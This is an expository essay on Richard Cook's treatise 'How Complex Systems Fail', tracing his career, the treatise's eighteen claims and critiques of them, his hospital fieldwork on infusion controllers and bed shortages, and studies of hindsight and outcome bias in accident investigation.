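# Richard I. Cook's "How Complex Systems Fail" and its use in AI safety

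## Cook's career and the eighteen claims of the treatise

Richard I. Cook (1953–2022) was an anesthesiologist and safety researcher who studied how accidents happen in hospitals and other hazardous workplaces, and why they usually don't. He first wrote *How Complex Systems Fail* in 1998. The treatise makes eighteen short claims about systems as different as hospitals, airlines and power stations. Its central idea is that a disaster in such a system requires several small faults to coincide. Some of those faults are always present, and workers usually keep them from combining. Cook concluded that looking for one "root cause" after an accident is a mistake. Engineers who run large websites took up the treatise about a decade later, and some writers on AI safety now apply it to their field, mostly by analogy.

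### Working life

Cook came to medicine from computing. He graduated from Lawrence University in Wisconsin in 1975, then worked at the computer maker Control Data Corporation on finite element analysis, a numerical method used to calculate things like stress in a structure. In 1980 he decided to go to medical school, partly because computers seemed likely to support clinical work one day, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook* (2022), by his colleagues David Woods, John Allspaw and Michael O'Connor. He received his medical degree from the University of Cincinnati in 1986 and joined the anesthesiology department at Ohio State University a year later. There he began a 33-year partnership with Woods, whose group studied how people and machines share difficult mental work. From 1994 to 2012 he worked at the University of Chicago, where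 he founded the Cognitive Technologies Laboratory. During those years he was active in the patient safety movement, which aimed to reduce the harm caused by medical care itself. He helped start the National Patient Safety Foundation in 1996 and advised the head of the US Veterans Health Administration from 1998 to 2000. In 2011 he sat on an Institute of Medicine panel on health software and dissented from its report, which he thought was too weak on the risks of bad design and the need for regulation.

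In 2004 Cook joined a meeting in Sweden at which Woods and Erik Hollnagel proposed what became resilience engineering, the field that studies how systems cope with surprise. He co-wrote three chapters of its first book. In 2012 the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm made him Sweden's first professor of patient safety. He left in 2015, returned to Ohio State and to software, and in 2017 founded the consulting firm Adaptive Capacity Labs with Allspaw and Woods. In their obituary of Cook, Allspaw and Woods call the treatise possibly his most influential paper. They were his friends and business partners, but the paper's reprints give their judgment some support. His most cited paper, according to O'Reilly's speaker biography *Richard Cook*, is "Going Solid", which is about hospitals that run out of slack.

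### The document

Cook issued the treatise from his Chicago laboratory rather than writing it for a journal. It first appeared on two pages of card stock, for quick reference at a time when few people could look such things up online. It fills about four ordinary pages, or eleven small ones in the booklet version. Each claim has a one-line heading and a paragraph of assertion beneath it.

"How Complex Systems Fail" presents almost no evidence for its claims. One of its two footnotes cites two works of social research on how people come to name causes, and the other, on hindsight, cites nothing. At the end of the booklet, Cook (1998) lists seven further works, all of which he wrote or co-wrote. The evidence is in those works, above all in *Behind Human Error* (1994), by Woods, Johannesen, Cook and colleagues, which contains many accident reports and citations.

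Allspaw reprinted the treatise for web engineers in Allspaw and Robbins (2010), *Web Operations*, and wrote that on first reading he was convinced Cook had meant it for their field. Ten years later, the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL reprinted it for air traffic controllers in its magazine, *Hindsight 31* (2020), without the footnotes and with a note that only typing errors had changed since 1998. The treatise has spread easily to new fields partly because Cook never defines a complex system. He writes of "all of the interesting systems" and gives three examples, which leaves the reader to decide whether a new case belongs with them.

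### Hazard, layered defenses and latent failures

Cook writes that transport, health care and power generation are hazardous by nature. People can sometimes change how often they are exposed to the hazard, but they cannot remove it from the process (claim 1). Because the consequences of failure are severe, organizations build up layers of technical, human and organizational defenses over time, such as backup systems, training, work rules and certification (claim 2). Together, these defenses stop most faults from becoming accidents, so a catastrophe requires several small faults to combine (claim 3).

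Some of those faults are latent failures, flaws already present in a system that do no visible harm until they combine with others. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, a maintenance error had left the emergency feedwater system unavailable, which had no effect until the plant needed the water. Cook argues that every complex system contains such flaws, and that the mix keeps changing as technology, work arrangements and repairs change (claim 4). The system therefore runs partly broken, and it keeps running because it has redundant parts and people can make it work despite the flaws (claim 5). Cook adds that catastrophe is possible at any time (claim 6).

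The heading of claim 6, "Catastrophe is always just around the corner", is stronger than the argument beneath it, which supports only a probability that never reaches zero. Cook gives no rate, and his own claim about successful defenses implies that the rate is low. The first six claims could all be true of a plant that ran for a century without disaster. Cook also concedes in claim 4 that the removal of latent failures is limited mainly by economic cost, and secondarily by the difficulty of recognizing them in advance. If money is the main limit, a richer or more willing organization could remove many of them.

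### People who both produce and protect

Practitioners encounter most of the faults that get past the engineered barriers. Cook uses "practitioner" for someone who operates the system directly, such as an anesthesiologist, a nurse or an on-call engineer. Practitioners work at the "sharp end", where people act on the hazardous process. Managers, designers and regulators are at the "blunt end" and shape the conditions in which practitioners act. The terms "sharp end" and "blunt end" come from the psychologist James Reason.

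Practitioners must produce the system's output and prevent accidents at the same time (claim 9). Outsiders tend to notice the first duty while things go well and the second after an accident. Every action a practitioner takes is a gamble because its outcome is uncertain (claim 10). People readily see this after a failure but seldom after a success, even though the decision may have been the same. Organizations often leave the balance between output, cost and acceptable risk vague, sometimes on purpose, and practitioners settle it by acting (claim 11). For example, a hospital may tell its staff to keep to the operating schedule and never compromise safety, which leaves an anesthesiologist with a doubtful case at the end of the day to choose between the two.

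Cook then argues that practitioners adapt the system from moment to moment: they move vulnerable parts out of harm's way, shift resources to where they expect demand, keep a line of retreat open and watch for early signs of trouble (claim 12). Resilience engineers call the ability of people and organizations to change how they work when events go beyond the plan "adaptive capacity". This capacity needs constant renewal because experts leave and technology changes, and an organization must divide its experts' time between the hardest cases and training successors (claim 13). Through such work people continuously create safety, mostly by choosing a familiar routine and occasionally by inventing something new (claim 17). They can do this only with some experience of failure, because they need to know where performance starts to deteriorate and becomes hard to recover, a region Cook calls the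 "edge of the envelope" (claim 18).

These claims draw on Cook's years of watching hospital work, and they present practitioners somewhat too favorably. Claim 12 describes adaptation in the cases where it turned out well, but adaptation can also remove defenses. Eight years before the treatise, Reason (1990) pointed out in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that a significant number of accidents begin when operators disable a safeguard to pursue a goal that seems sensible at the time. At Chernobyl, the test plan itself called for the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling, and they removed the reactor's remaining defenses as they improvised in an unstable and unfamiliar power range.

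### New technology, and safety as a property of the whole

Claim 14 is that change can introduce new kinds of failure. In a system with few accidents, managers bring in new technology to remove small, frequent failures, but the technology can make rarer and much larger ones possible. Because large failures are rare, several more changes may follow before one occurs, and by then it is hard to tell which change contributed. The mechanism is believable, and the operating-room devices that Cook studied fit it. But the same difficulty makes it hard to show that a new technology made things worse, and Cook offers no count of accidents added against accidents removed.

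In claim 16, Cook states that safety belongs to the system and not to any person, device or department in it. He calls it emergent, meaning it arises from the way the parts work together, so no one can buy or install it. Woods and colleagues quote a study by Hughes, Randall and Shapiro that illustrates this in British air traffic control. The equipment failed regularly during several months of the fieldwork, the rules could not cover every situation, and the controllers were as prone to error as anyone else. The researchers attributed the system's reliability to how controllers, chiefs and assistants worked together.

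### Cause and hindsight

Cook's remaining claims concern what people do after an accident. He denies that complex accidents have a root cause, meaning a single fault to which an investigation can trace them (claim 7). He attributes the search for one to a social need to blame something specific. Hindsight bias makes the search easier, because people who know the outcome tend to judge that it was foreseeable and that the practitioner should have seen it coming (claim 8). An inquiry that stops at "human error" produces remedies that obstruct the act blamed for the accident. Cook expects these remedies to do little good, because the latent failures keep changing, so the same accident is very unlikely to recur. He also expects them to do some harm, because they add complexity and tight coupling (claim 15). In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other so closely that trouble in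 one spreads quickly and leaves little time to respond.

To show that complex systems run in a degraded state, Cook notes that reviews after accidents nearly always find a history of near-catastrophes. Three claims later, he calls such reviews inaccurate about human performance. These statements are in some tension. They are compatible if reviewers are better at recording events than at judging people, but Cook does not make that distinction.

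The case against root causes, laid out in order, is this:

1. Layered defenses stop almost any single fault.
2. An accident that does occur therefore had several contributors.
3. Each contributor was necessary. Without it, this accident would not have happened.
4. None was sufficient. Alone, it would have caused no accident.
5. Only the combination was sufficient.
6. So no investigator can isolate one contributor as the cause.

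Steps 3 to 5 mean that the accident happens when all the contributors are present and does not happen if any one is missing. Step 6 follows if "root cause" means a fault that is sufficient by itself, but many people use the phrase in a weaker sense. Reason starts from almost the same premise and still writes of "root causes" in the plural. He cites a nuclear industry analysis that found 387 of them in 180 event reports, a little over two per event. Investigators usually need to know which contributor to fix first, and steps 1 to 6 do not address that.

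Faults that were equally necessary to one accident can differ greatly in importance over many accidents, even if repair costs are ignored. Suppose that fault A is present on one day in ten, that faults B, C, D and E are each present on one day in a hundred, and that all five come and go independently. One kind of accident needs A, B and C together, and another needs A, D and E. Each kind then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, on any given day. A, B and C are equally necessary to an accident of the first kind, but removing B would roughly halve the total risk, while removing A would eliminate it.

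Woods and colleagues describe a real case that bears this out. In May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil pressure in all three engines. Two of them stopped, and the third gave out at about the time the crew landed. The night before, mechanics had installed a new master chip detector in each engine without its O-rings, the seals that keep oil from leaking. They normally took the detectors from their foreman's cabinet with the seals already fitted. That night the cabinet was empty, so they went to the stockroom, where the detectors came in sealed packages without O-rings. The work card included a step for installing new seals, but someone else had always done that, and the mechanics were used to initialing the step. They fitted the detectors by feel in poor light. Then they ran the engines to check for leaks, as the procedure required, but the card did not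 specify how long to run them, and they stopped too soon.

No single item on that list would have brought the aircraft down, so Cook is right that none of them explains the incident alone. But they are not equally worth fixing. The empty cabinet was a chance trigger, whereas a leak test with a stated minimum time would have caught missing seals whatever the reason they were missing, and probably other sealing faults too. It is also unclear whether every item was necessary in the sense of step 3. Woods and colleagues distinguish the points where a difference might have prevented the incident from factors, such as the lighting, that "may have played a role". A factor can make an accident more likely without being necessary for it, and Cook's conjunction of necessary causes does not account for such factors.

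The case is also evidence both for and against claim 15. The airline had already had eight incidents involving defective O-rings or badly installed chip detectors. The Federal Aviation Administration had blamed the individual mechanics, and the airline had posted notices about checking the seals. Cook expects such narrow remedies to fail, and this one did. But he also holds that the mixture of latent failures changes too fast for the same accident to happen again. Here much the same fault kept recurring because the conditions behind it had not changed.

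The engines illustrate another weakness, in step 1. The number of layers of defense is weak evidence of safety until someone has checked what the layers have in common. Three engines protect an aircraft only to the extent that they fail independently, and the same maintenance practice had affected all three in one night. The pilot thought a simultaneous failure was impossible and suspected the electrical system.

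### What Reason, Perrow, high-reliability researchers and Leveson would dispute

Many of the treatise's ideas were in circulation before 1998. Reason had described disasters as the meeting of many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". *Behind Human Error* credits him with the latent-failure model, but the treatise does not mention him. He later pictured the same idea as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defense with holes that open and close, and harm gets through when the holes line up. The diagram became so common that the safety expert Ronald Westrum, quoted in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, recalled a conference where six speakers in a row showed it.

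Reason and Cook differed over how to improve safety. Reason agreed that nobody can foresee all the local events that trigger an accident, but he argued that people with access to a system and knowledge of it can assess its latent failures beforehand, and that safety work should concentrate there. He distinguished types of failure from tokens, the particular unsafe acts that result. Poor training is a type, and correcting it is a better target than any single act because it removes a whole class of them. In the nuclear data, only about 8% of the root causes began with the operators, and most lay in maintenance or in decisions by the organization and its managers. Reason therefore looked for improvement at the blunt end, while Cook looked mainly at the sharp end. Reason acknowledged that his theory would be of no use if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, and in 1990 he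 was still calling for general indicators that would show they could be identified earlier.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts are tightly coupled and interact in ways nobody can anticipate. Cook's claims 3 and 6 are close to this. But Perrow sorted technologies by those two properties and thought a few were too dangerous to keep, whereas Cook puts transport, health care and power generation in one class. Perrow would probably also have doubted that people continuously create safety in the worst cases, because adapting takes time that tight coupling removes.

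Researchers on high-reliability organizations started from the opposite observation, that some hazardous organizations hardly ever fail badly. Todd La Porte's group at Berkeley, whose work Reason summarizes, studied US air traffic control, a Californian power utility and two nuclear aircraft carriers. Each ran by rank and standard procedure in quiet periods, but under heavy load authority passed to whoever had the skill. When an air traffic controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered behind, pointed silently at danger spots and left once the load eased. In emergencies, the organizations switched to a third arrangement, with duties that everyone had rehearsed. These findings support Cook's account of adaptation but fit less well with the pessimism of claim 6. They also suggest that organizations can partly design the adaptability that Cook credits to individual practitioners.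 Reason thought it too early to tell whether anyone could build such an organization from the start or whether it had to develop over years of hazardous operation.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagrees with Cook most fundamentally, because she rejects the idea that accidents are made of failures. She told the magazine *Control* that more and more accidents happen "even though nothing failed". For example, two pieces of software can each meet their specification and together drive a plant into a dangerous state. If she is right, claim 3, that catastrophe requires multiple failures, is wrong as stated, because a catastrophe can happen without any. Her alternative, STAMP (systems-theoretic accident model and processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators ask which limits on the system's behavior the designers, managers, operators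 and software should have enforced, and why they did not. In Leveson (2020), *Safety III*, she classifies the Swiss cheese model as a linear chain of failure events, and Cook's description of shields that block failure "trajectories" is open to the same objection. A defender of Cook could count a flawed design as a failure even when every part works, but claim 3 would then be nearly empty, because a failure could be found in any accident.

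Leveson agrees with Cook that safety is emergent, but she draws a more hopeful conclusion. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from the MIT group working on STAMP, argues that engineers can often eliminate a hazard or make it much less likely without adding redundancy, for instance by substituting a harmless material for a dangerous one or by loosening the coupling between parts. They usually cannot predict every accident scenario, but they can prevent whole classes of accident by analyzing hazards thoroughly. This partly answers claim 1, that the processes are irreducibly hazardous. Nobody can make surgery harmless, but connectors shaped to reduce wiring errors, one of the paper's examples, leave practitioners with fewer faults to catch to the extent that they work.

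## What Cook observed in hospitals: adaptation, automation and overload

Cook and his colleagues did much of their fieldwork in heart surgery operating rooms. They watched clinicians work, interviewed them after things went wrong and reconstructed incidents step by step. These methods are good for learning how people do a job, which often differs from what managers and equipment designers imagine, but much less useful for estimating how often anything happens.

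### A monitor that needed attention

During heart surgery, an anesthesiologist follows blood pressure, heart rate and several other measurements at once. Each used to come from a separate device with its own display. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) studied how physicians learned to use a newly introduced computer system that put all the measurements on one screen, with windows and menus.

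The new screen gave physicians many ways to arrange the data, but each took some work. They had to remember where things were in the menus and occasionally clear away windows that might cover something important. They needed the most information when the patient was in trouble, so the extra work came when they had the least time for it. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for machines that save effort in quiet periods and add it in busy ones.

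The physicians gave up most of the system's flexibility. They settled on one fixed layout, made adjustments during quiet periods and kept to a few familiar routes through the menus. An earlier report on the study, *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, describes this as tailoring, in which users changed both the system and their own tasks.

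This is good evidence for the treatise's claim that practitioners adapt a system from moment to moment, but weaker evidence for its claim that new technology brings new kinds of failure. The account in *Behind Human Error* shows that the monitor created new work, but it does not compare errors or patient outcomes before and after the change. Woods and Nadine Sarter found the same pattern among airline pilots, who tended to abandon the more complex modes of their flight computers in crowded airspace and spoke of "escaping" from the computer.

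### A drug that kept flowing

Cook had stronger evidence of danger from another device, an infusion controller, which regulates the flow of a drug from a hanging bag into the patient. The user sets a target in drops per minute, and the controller counts the drops falling through a small chamber and adjusts the flow to match. If it cannot regulate the flow, it stops and sounds an alarm. An anesthesiologist in heart surgery may have up to six controllers set up at once, with potent drugs that raise or lower blood pressure.

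In a series of incidents, patients received a drug from a controller that should have been off or halted. Cook and his colleagues questioned the physicians in detail and then observed the device in use. Cook, Woods and Howie published the full account in 1992. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, reconstruct one of the incidents, which took place during a coronary bypass operation:

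1. One of five controllers was assembled in a way that let fluid run freely through it. This had no effect at first, because a stopcock (a small valve) further down the tube was closed.
2. When the surgeon opened the patient's chest, the systolic blood pressure was above 160. The anesthesiologist started nitroprusside, a drug that lowers it, at 10 drops a minute. Nothing could flow past the closed stopcock, and the alarm sounded.
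3. The anesthesiologist found the stopcock, opened it and restarted the controller. The drug now ran through in a continuous stream. Because the stream did not break into drops, the controller counted none and gave the same alarm as before.
4. The blood pressure was already falling, so the anesthesiologist decided that the patient no longer needed the drug and pressed "off". This cut the power to the controller but did not close the tube.
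5. The systolic pressure fell below 60. Extra fluid did not help, but repeated doses of two drugs that raise blood pressure did, and the team quickly put the patient on the heart-lung machine.
6. The physicians later found the nitroprusside bag empty. It had held 50 milligrams in 250 milliliters of fluid.

The patient suffered no lasting harm. The physicians were fairly experienced with the device, but they had little chance of seeing the flow because a sensor covered the drip chamber, an aluminum shield hid the shrinking bag, and the tubes from several controllers were hard to trace. The physicians looked at the bags only when they went to hang another.

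The stopcock had been left closed by mistake. For a few minutes only that kept the drug out of the patient, and opening it started the emergency. The episode closely fits Cook's account of latent failures, since the faulty assembly, uninformative alarm and ambiguous "off" button caused harm only in combination.

The incidents also support the claim that practitioners create safety. In every incident, the physicians treated the patient's changing condition appropriately without knowing its cause, and no patient came to harm. But the physicians had been much less successful at prevention. They knew that the controllers were easy to set up wrongly, but their own precautions were largely ineffective, according to *Behind Human Error*. A clamp that shut the tube whenever the controller was off would have stopped this emergency at step 4, regardless of the staff's skill. The record of recovery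 may also be perfect partly because fatal incidents went unrecognized. If a heart patient had died in the same way, the staff might have attributed the death to heart disease and never suspected the controller.

### The dissent on health software

By 2011, when Cook sat on the Institute of Medicine's panel, the US government had committed $32 billion to health IT, which includes electronic records, drug ordering and the delivery of test results. Cook (2012), in *Dissenting Statement*, argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate these systems as class III medical devices. US law sorts devices by risk, with tongue depressors in class I and hearing aids in class II. Class III is for devices that sustain life, do much to prevent harm to health or may present an unreasonable risk. Makers generally need the FDA's approval before selling them.

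Cook relied partly on the vendors' own claims. They promoted the software as a way to prevent clinical errors, so by their account it was of substantial importance in preventing harm. But when a system crashed, its owners invariably announced that no patient had suffered. Cook replied that if this was true, the case for health IT "must be weak indeed". He also pointed out that most devices affect a few hundred or a few thousand patients, whereas health IT was on its way to affecting everyone in the country.

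His remaining reason was that the software had already killed or maimed at least a few people. Nobody knew how many, because vendors had no duty to report injuries and could restrict customers by contract from discussing problems openly. In one case Cook described, an ultrasound report in a patient's electronic record appeared to show a failed pregnancy, and a few days later she had a procedure to empty the uterus. Four weeks after that, she came to the emergency room with abdominal pain, and a new scan showed a 21-week pregnancy. The damaged fetus was born at 26 weeks. The original ultrasound report was several weeks older than the record in which it appeared, but it had been carried forward from an earlier entry and looked current.

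Most of the panel preferred to wait before regulating. According to PSQH's *IOM Issues Report on Patient Safety and Health IT* (2011), the panel asked the health secretary to publish, within 12 months, a plan for reducing the risks and to report on progress every year. If regulation proved necessary, the panel wanted a more flexible scheme outside the existing device classes. The trade publication Pink Sheet quoted the chair, Gail Warden, as objecting that the dissent "makes no mention" of what class III rules could do to innovation. Cook told American Medical News (2011) that spending on this scale and only then looking at patient safety "borders on recklessness".

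Warden's objection is fair, because Cook did not discuss innovation and slow approval could delay repairs to dangerous software as well as new products. But Cook conceded more than the label "class III" suggests. He accepted that health IT might need a class of its own, that the FDA would need more resources and new methods, and that classification alone would not make the software safe. His best-supported point, that nobody was systematically looking for injuries, supports compulsory reporting more strongly than approval before sale. The dissent also shows that Cook did not want regulators to leave practitioners to cope with whatever vendors sold, though readers of the treatise might infer otherwise from his view that practitioners create safety.

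### A hospital with no free beds

Software can tie the parts of a hospital closely together, and so can a shortage of beds. Cook and Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer known for his work on human error and risk, describe how this happens in *Going solid* (2005).

The title is slang from nuclear power. A steam boiler normally contains both water and steam. Steam compresses easily, so it cushions changes in pressure. If the boiler fills completely with water, operators say it has "gone solid". Water hardly compresses, so a small change in temperature or volume can cause a large change in pressure, and the boiler suddenly becomes hard to control.

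In a hospital, empty beds do the work of the steam. Each unit usually has its own staff and some room to spare. If intensive care is full, a new patient can wait in the recovery room or the emergency room, and other units hardly notice. Once every unit is full, there is nowhere to wait. Cook and Rasmussen give an example from a large American hospital, in which the delay ran backward through four patients:

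- Patient D, in an ordinary ward, was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to provide transport.
- Patient C was well enough to leave intensive care but needed D's bed.
- Patient B needed intensive care but was in the recovery room, because C was still in the intensive-care bed.
- Patient A, whose routine operation was nearly over, had to stay in the operating room, because B and others had filled the recovery room.

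A discharged patient's late ride home was now delaying surgery. This lasted about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched the expected end of each operation to an expected discharge, senior managers took part in decisions about single beds, and the hospital created a new nursing post to allocate beds. In another case, a team had already anesthetized a patient when the intensive-care patient whose bed was due to be freed got worse, so the team canceled the operation. The team had started without a bed because it had become routine to begin in the hope that one would open up.

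Counting each unit as a separate buffer makes it easy to underestimate the danger, because each unit's overflow goes to the others and they tend to fill together. Suppose that intensive care, the recovery room and the wards are each full on one day in five. If they filled independently, all three would be full on only one day in 125. With shared overflow, this could happen far more often. The three Eastern Air Lines engines had a similar weakness.

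Practitioners also deliberately use up spare capacity. Cook and Woods describe a weekend when a team of four anesthesia physicians, three of them trainees, faced five emergency operations in two buildings. The hospital expected the team to keep someone free for trauma patients, but the physician in charge broke that rule and committed everyone for about an hour. The urgent operations were soon over and no trauma patient arrived, but the same decision would have looked reckless if one had.

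In a solid hospital, some of this adaptation makes matters worse. Cook and Rasmussen report that staff may exaggerate how sick their patients are to get more nurses, or delay an admission by claiming that a bed is being cleaned. A physician may keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone awaiting surgery. Each trick helps one unit but takes capacity from the rest, so the hospital stays solid for longer. The treatise describes practitioners shifting resources to protect a system, but not hiding them.

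Cook and Rasmussen explain the wider risk with a model that Rasmussen published in 1997. It represents a hospital's current way of working as a point inside three boundaries. The hospital fails financially if it crosses the first, gives staff more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the point away from the first two boundaries and so toward the third. Organizations therefore set a safety margin short of the accident boundary. People sometimes cross the margin, usually without an accident, and over time they come to treat the new position as normal. A painful and well-publicized accident tends to move the margin back.

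Going solid adds larger and more sudden movements to this slow drift. If a hospital is ten units from the accident boundary and never moves more than one unit in a day, its staff have time to notice a bad trend and reverse it, but if it can move twelve units in a day, they may have no warning. Cook and Rasmussen thought safety work concentrated on the pressures and the boundaries and largely ignored the size of these movements. They expected new software to help less than its supporters hoped, because hospitals might use any gain in safety to run closer to the limit and the software would couple departments more tightly. They also acknowledged that a solid hospital may do well financially, because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

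The bed chain is convincing because each link is visible and removing any one of them would have freed the operating room. The model is harder to test. Cook and Rasmussen admit that only accidents give clear information about where the accident boundary is, so a supporter of the model can explain either outcome afterwards by saying that the hospital stayed inside the boundary or crossed it. They say that going solid makes accidents more likely, but they report no accident rates for full and less full periods, and they ask for measurements that would allow the comparison. In *Emergency Department Crowding*, Morrison and Wears simulated an emergency department, which became more resilient if it had either fewer constraints on beds or staff who were better able to cope. That supports the mechanism, but a simplified simulation depends on its assumptions and cannot supply the missing accident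 rates.

### How often adaptation works

Cook, Render and Woods (2000) wrote in *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety* that gaps, or breaks in a patient's care, rarely lead to open failure because clinicians expect them, find them and bridge them. A gap can occur when information goes missing or treatment loses momentum. Gaps are easiest to see where responsibility passes from one person or department to another. They wanted safety research to pay more attention to how individual clinicians handle gaps.

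"Rarely" is a claim about frequency, but the article is a commentary built around two well-publicized cases. Counting would also be difficult. According to the article, bridging is so much a part of ordinary work that clinicians do not notice it as a separate activity, so a researcher cannot simply ask them how often they do it. Cook also co-wrote *The Messy Details* (2004), the introduction to a set of papers that study technical work in health care by various methods. In "Taking Things in One's Stride" (2006), he and Christopher Nemeth analyzed two episodes in which people coped well with sudden demands, one of them a hospital's response to a bus bombing in Israel. Such episodes can show how skilled people reorganize their work under pressure, but not how often such efforts fail, because Cook and Nemeth chose them as successes.

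Simulator studies can better estimate how often physicians make a particular mistake, because researchers can give many physicians the same emergency. *Behind Human Error* cites a study by Schwid and O'Donnell (1992) in which about a third of the physicians undertreated a serious fall in blood pressure while concentrating on finding its source. The physicians in the infusion incidents avoided that mistake. People may behave differently when no real patient is at risk, but the result suggests that those incidents showed practitioners at their best.

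It can be just as hard to tell whether a practitioner's actions caused harm. Cook and Woods describe a patient who had signs of heart failure and also had too little fluid in the circulation, because of high blood sugar and earlier treatment with a diuretic. The anesthetist treated the patient's low oxygen and high blood pressure one at a time and missed the fluid shortage, which is probably why the blood pressure then fell much further than intended. The patient had a heart attack. Senior colleagues who reviewed the case harshly criticized the treatment, but the patient had been likely to have a heart attack anyway, and nobody could establish whether the anesthetist had caused it.

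## What studies of accidents and software outages show about cause and blame

The senior colleagues who criticized that anesthetist already knew the patient had suffered a heart attack. Cook claims that knowing the outcome distorts judgment (claim 8, on hindsight). This claim has better support than most of the treatise because researchers have tested it in controlled experiments.

### Judging when the outcome is known

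The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in 1975, and a journal on health care quality later reprinted the study as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. About 370 students at two Israeli universities read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Fischhoff told the rest that one of the outcomes had happened, and varied which one.

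Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who believed the British had won gave 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, people rated an outcome as more probable if they thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, the average difference was still 9.2 points.

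The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew no outcome rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the British had won rated it at 5.8. An accident investigator who knows the outcome may select facts in the same way and then conclude that they pointed clearly to the accident.

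Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a mean effect of 0.6 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled estimate was only 0.12. Both failed replications also looked at depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. The bias is probably real, but its size in studies that use short written stories is uncertain.

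*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) is more directly relevant to blame. In this study, 112 practicing anesthesiologists rated the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. Each case also had an invented version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer rated one version, without knowing the purpose of the study. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

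Psychologists usually call this outcome bias and distinguish it from hindsight bias, because the reviewers were rating the quality of care, not how foreseeable the result was. Cook and his colleagues treat the two together. The effect was clear in only 15 of the 21 pairs, but the reviewers were experts judging the kind of work they did themselves, and many of them still rated identical care differently depending on the outcome.

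### First and second stories

In December 1997, about 20 safety researchers and about 20 health care leaders met for a workshop in Chicago. The workshop report, *A Tale of Two Stories* (1998), by Cook, Woods and Miller, distinguishes two ways of explaining an accident. The "first story" is the simple explanation people give once they know the outcome, usually that someone close to the accident made an error that more care would have prevented. The "second story" describes the weaknesses in the wider system, how practitioners normally cope with them, and why their efforts failed this time.

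One of the workshop's cases involved Willie King, a Florida patient whose surgeon amputated the wrong leg. Public attention centered on the surgeon, and regulators revoked the surgeon's license to "send a message". Cook, Woods and Miller wanted to know more about the hospital's defenses. Because bodies are symmetrical, surgeons always run some risk of operating on the wrong side, and hospitals have several checks against it. In this case all the checks failed, and the authors suspected that organizations under pressure could not keep such checks working.

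This second story is plausible, but it is more a proposal than a finding. Nobody had investigated the accident independently, so the workshop relied mostly on newspaper articles and a hearing officer's document. In a note, the authors also mention later reports that the same surgeon had been involved in a case with the wrong patient. They see signs of a deeper story there too, and they may be right, but a second incident makes it harder to leave the surgeon out of the explanation. In *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, Woods and Cook (1999) wrote that lessons from first stories are "ineffective for increasing safety", which is too strong if some practitioners are more dangerous than others.

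Cook, Woods and Miller have better evidence for their account of gallbladder surgery. Surgeons had begun removing the gallbladder through small incisions while watching their work on a video screen. Patients recovered faster, but injuries to the common bile duct became more frequent and more severe. Surgeons who were new to the technique had a higher injury rate, which suggests a first story about inexperience. Cook, Woods and Miller point out that no surgeon knowingly cuts the common duct. A surgeon who cannot identify the anatomy on the screen can switch to an open operation, but deciding when to switch is hard.

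Dominguez and colleagues studied that decision by showing 20 surgeons and surgical residents a video of a difficult operation. The viewers saw exactly what the original surgeon had seen, and as the case went on they commented and said how comfortable they were with continuing. The researchers could therefore record judgments while the anatomy was still uncertain, instead of reconstructing them after an injury. The results suggested that better visual aids and training with difficult videos could help, but the study did not measure whether either would reduce injuries. Cook, Woods and Miller add that colleagues and administrators may regard a switch to open surgery as unnecessary once it has gone well, and that their reactions can influence the surgeon's next decision.

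For this kind of analysis, *Behind Human Error* examines what practitioners knew and could bring to mind, where their attention was as events developed, and how they balanced conflicting goals. In the gallbladder case, an investigator would ask whether the surgeon knew the possible variations in anatomy, which cues on the screen the surgeon noticed, and how the surgeon weighed a faster recovery against the risk of injury. The answers lead toward the blunt end, because managers and equipment makers influence training, displays and incentives. The method helps explain an action, but someone still has to judge whether the action was good enough, preferably without knowing the outcome.

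### Why organizations stop at human error

Woods and Cook observed in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* (1999) that a verdict of human error usually ends an investigation and stops people from learning more. One of their examples is David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory who was fired in the 1790s because his timings of stars differed from his superior's. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later compared observers and found wide differences among them. Observers had to combine the sound of a clock with the sight of a star crossing a hairline in the telescope, and *Perspectives on Human Error* (Woods and Cook, 1999) points out that firing Kinnebrook did not change what made this difficult.

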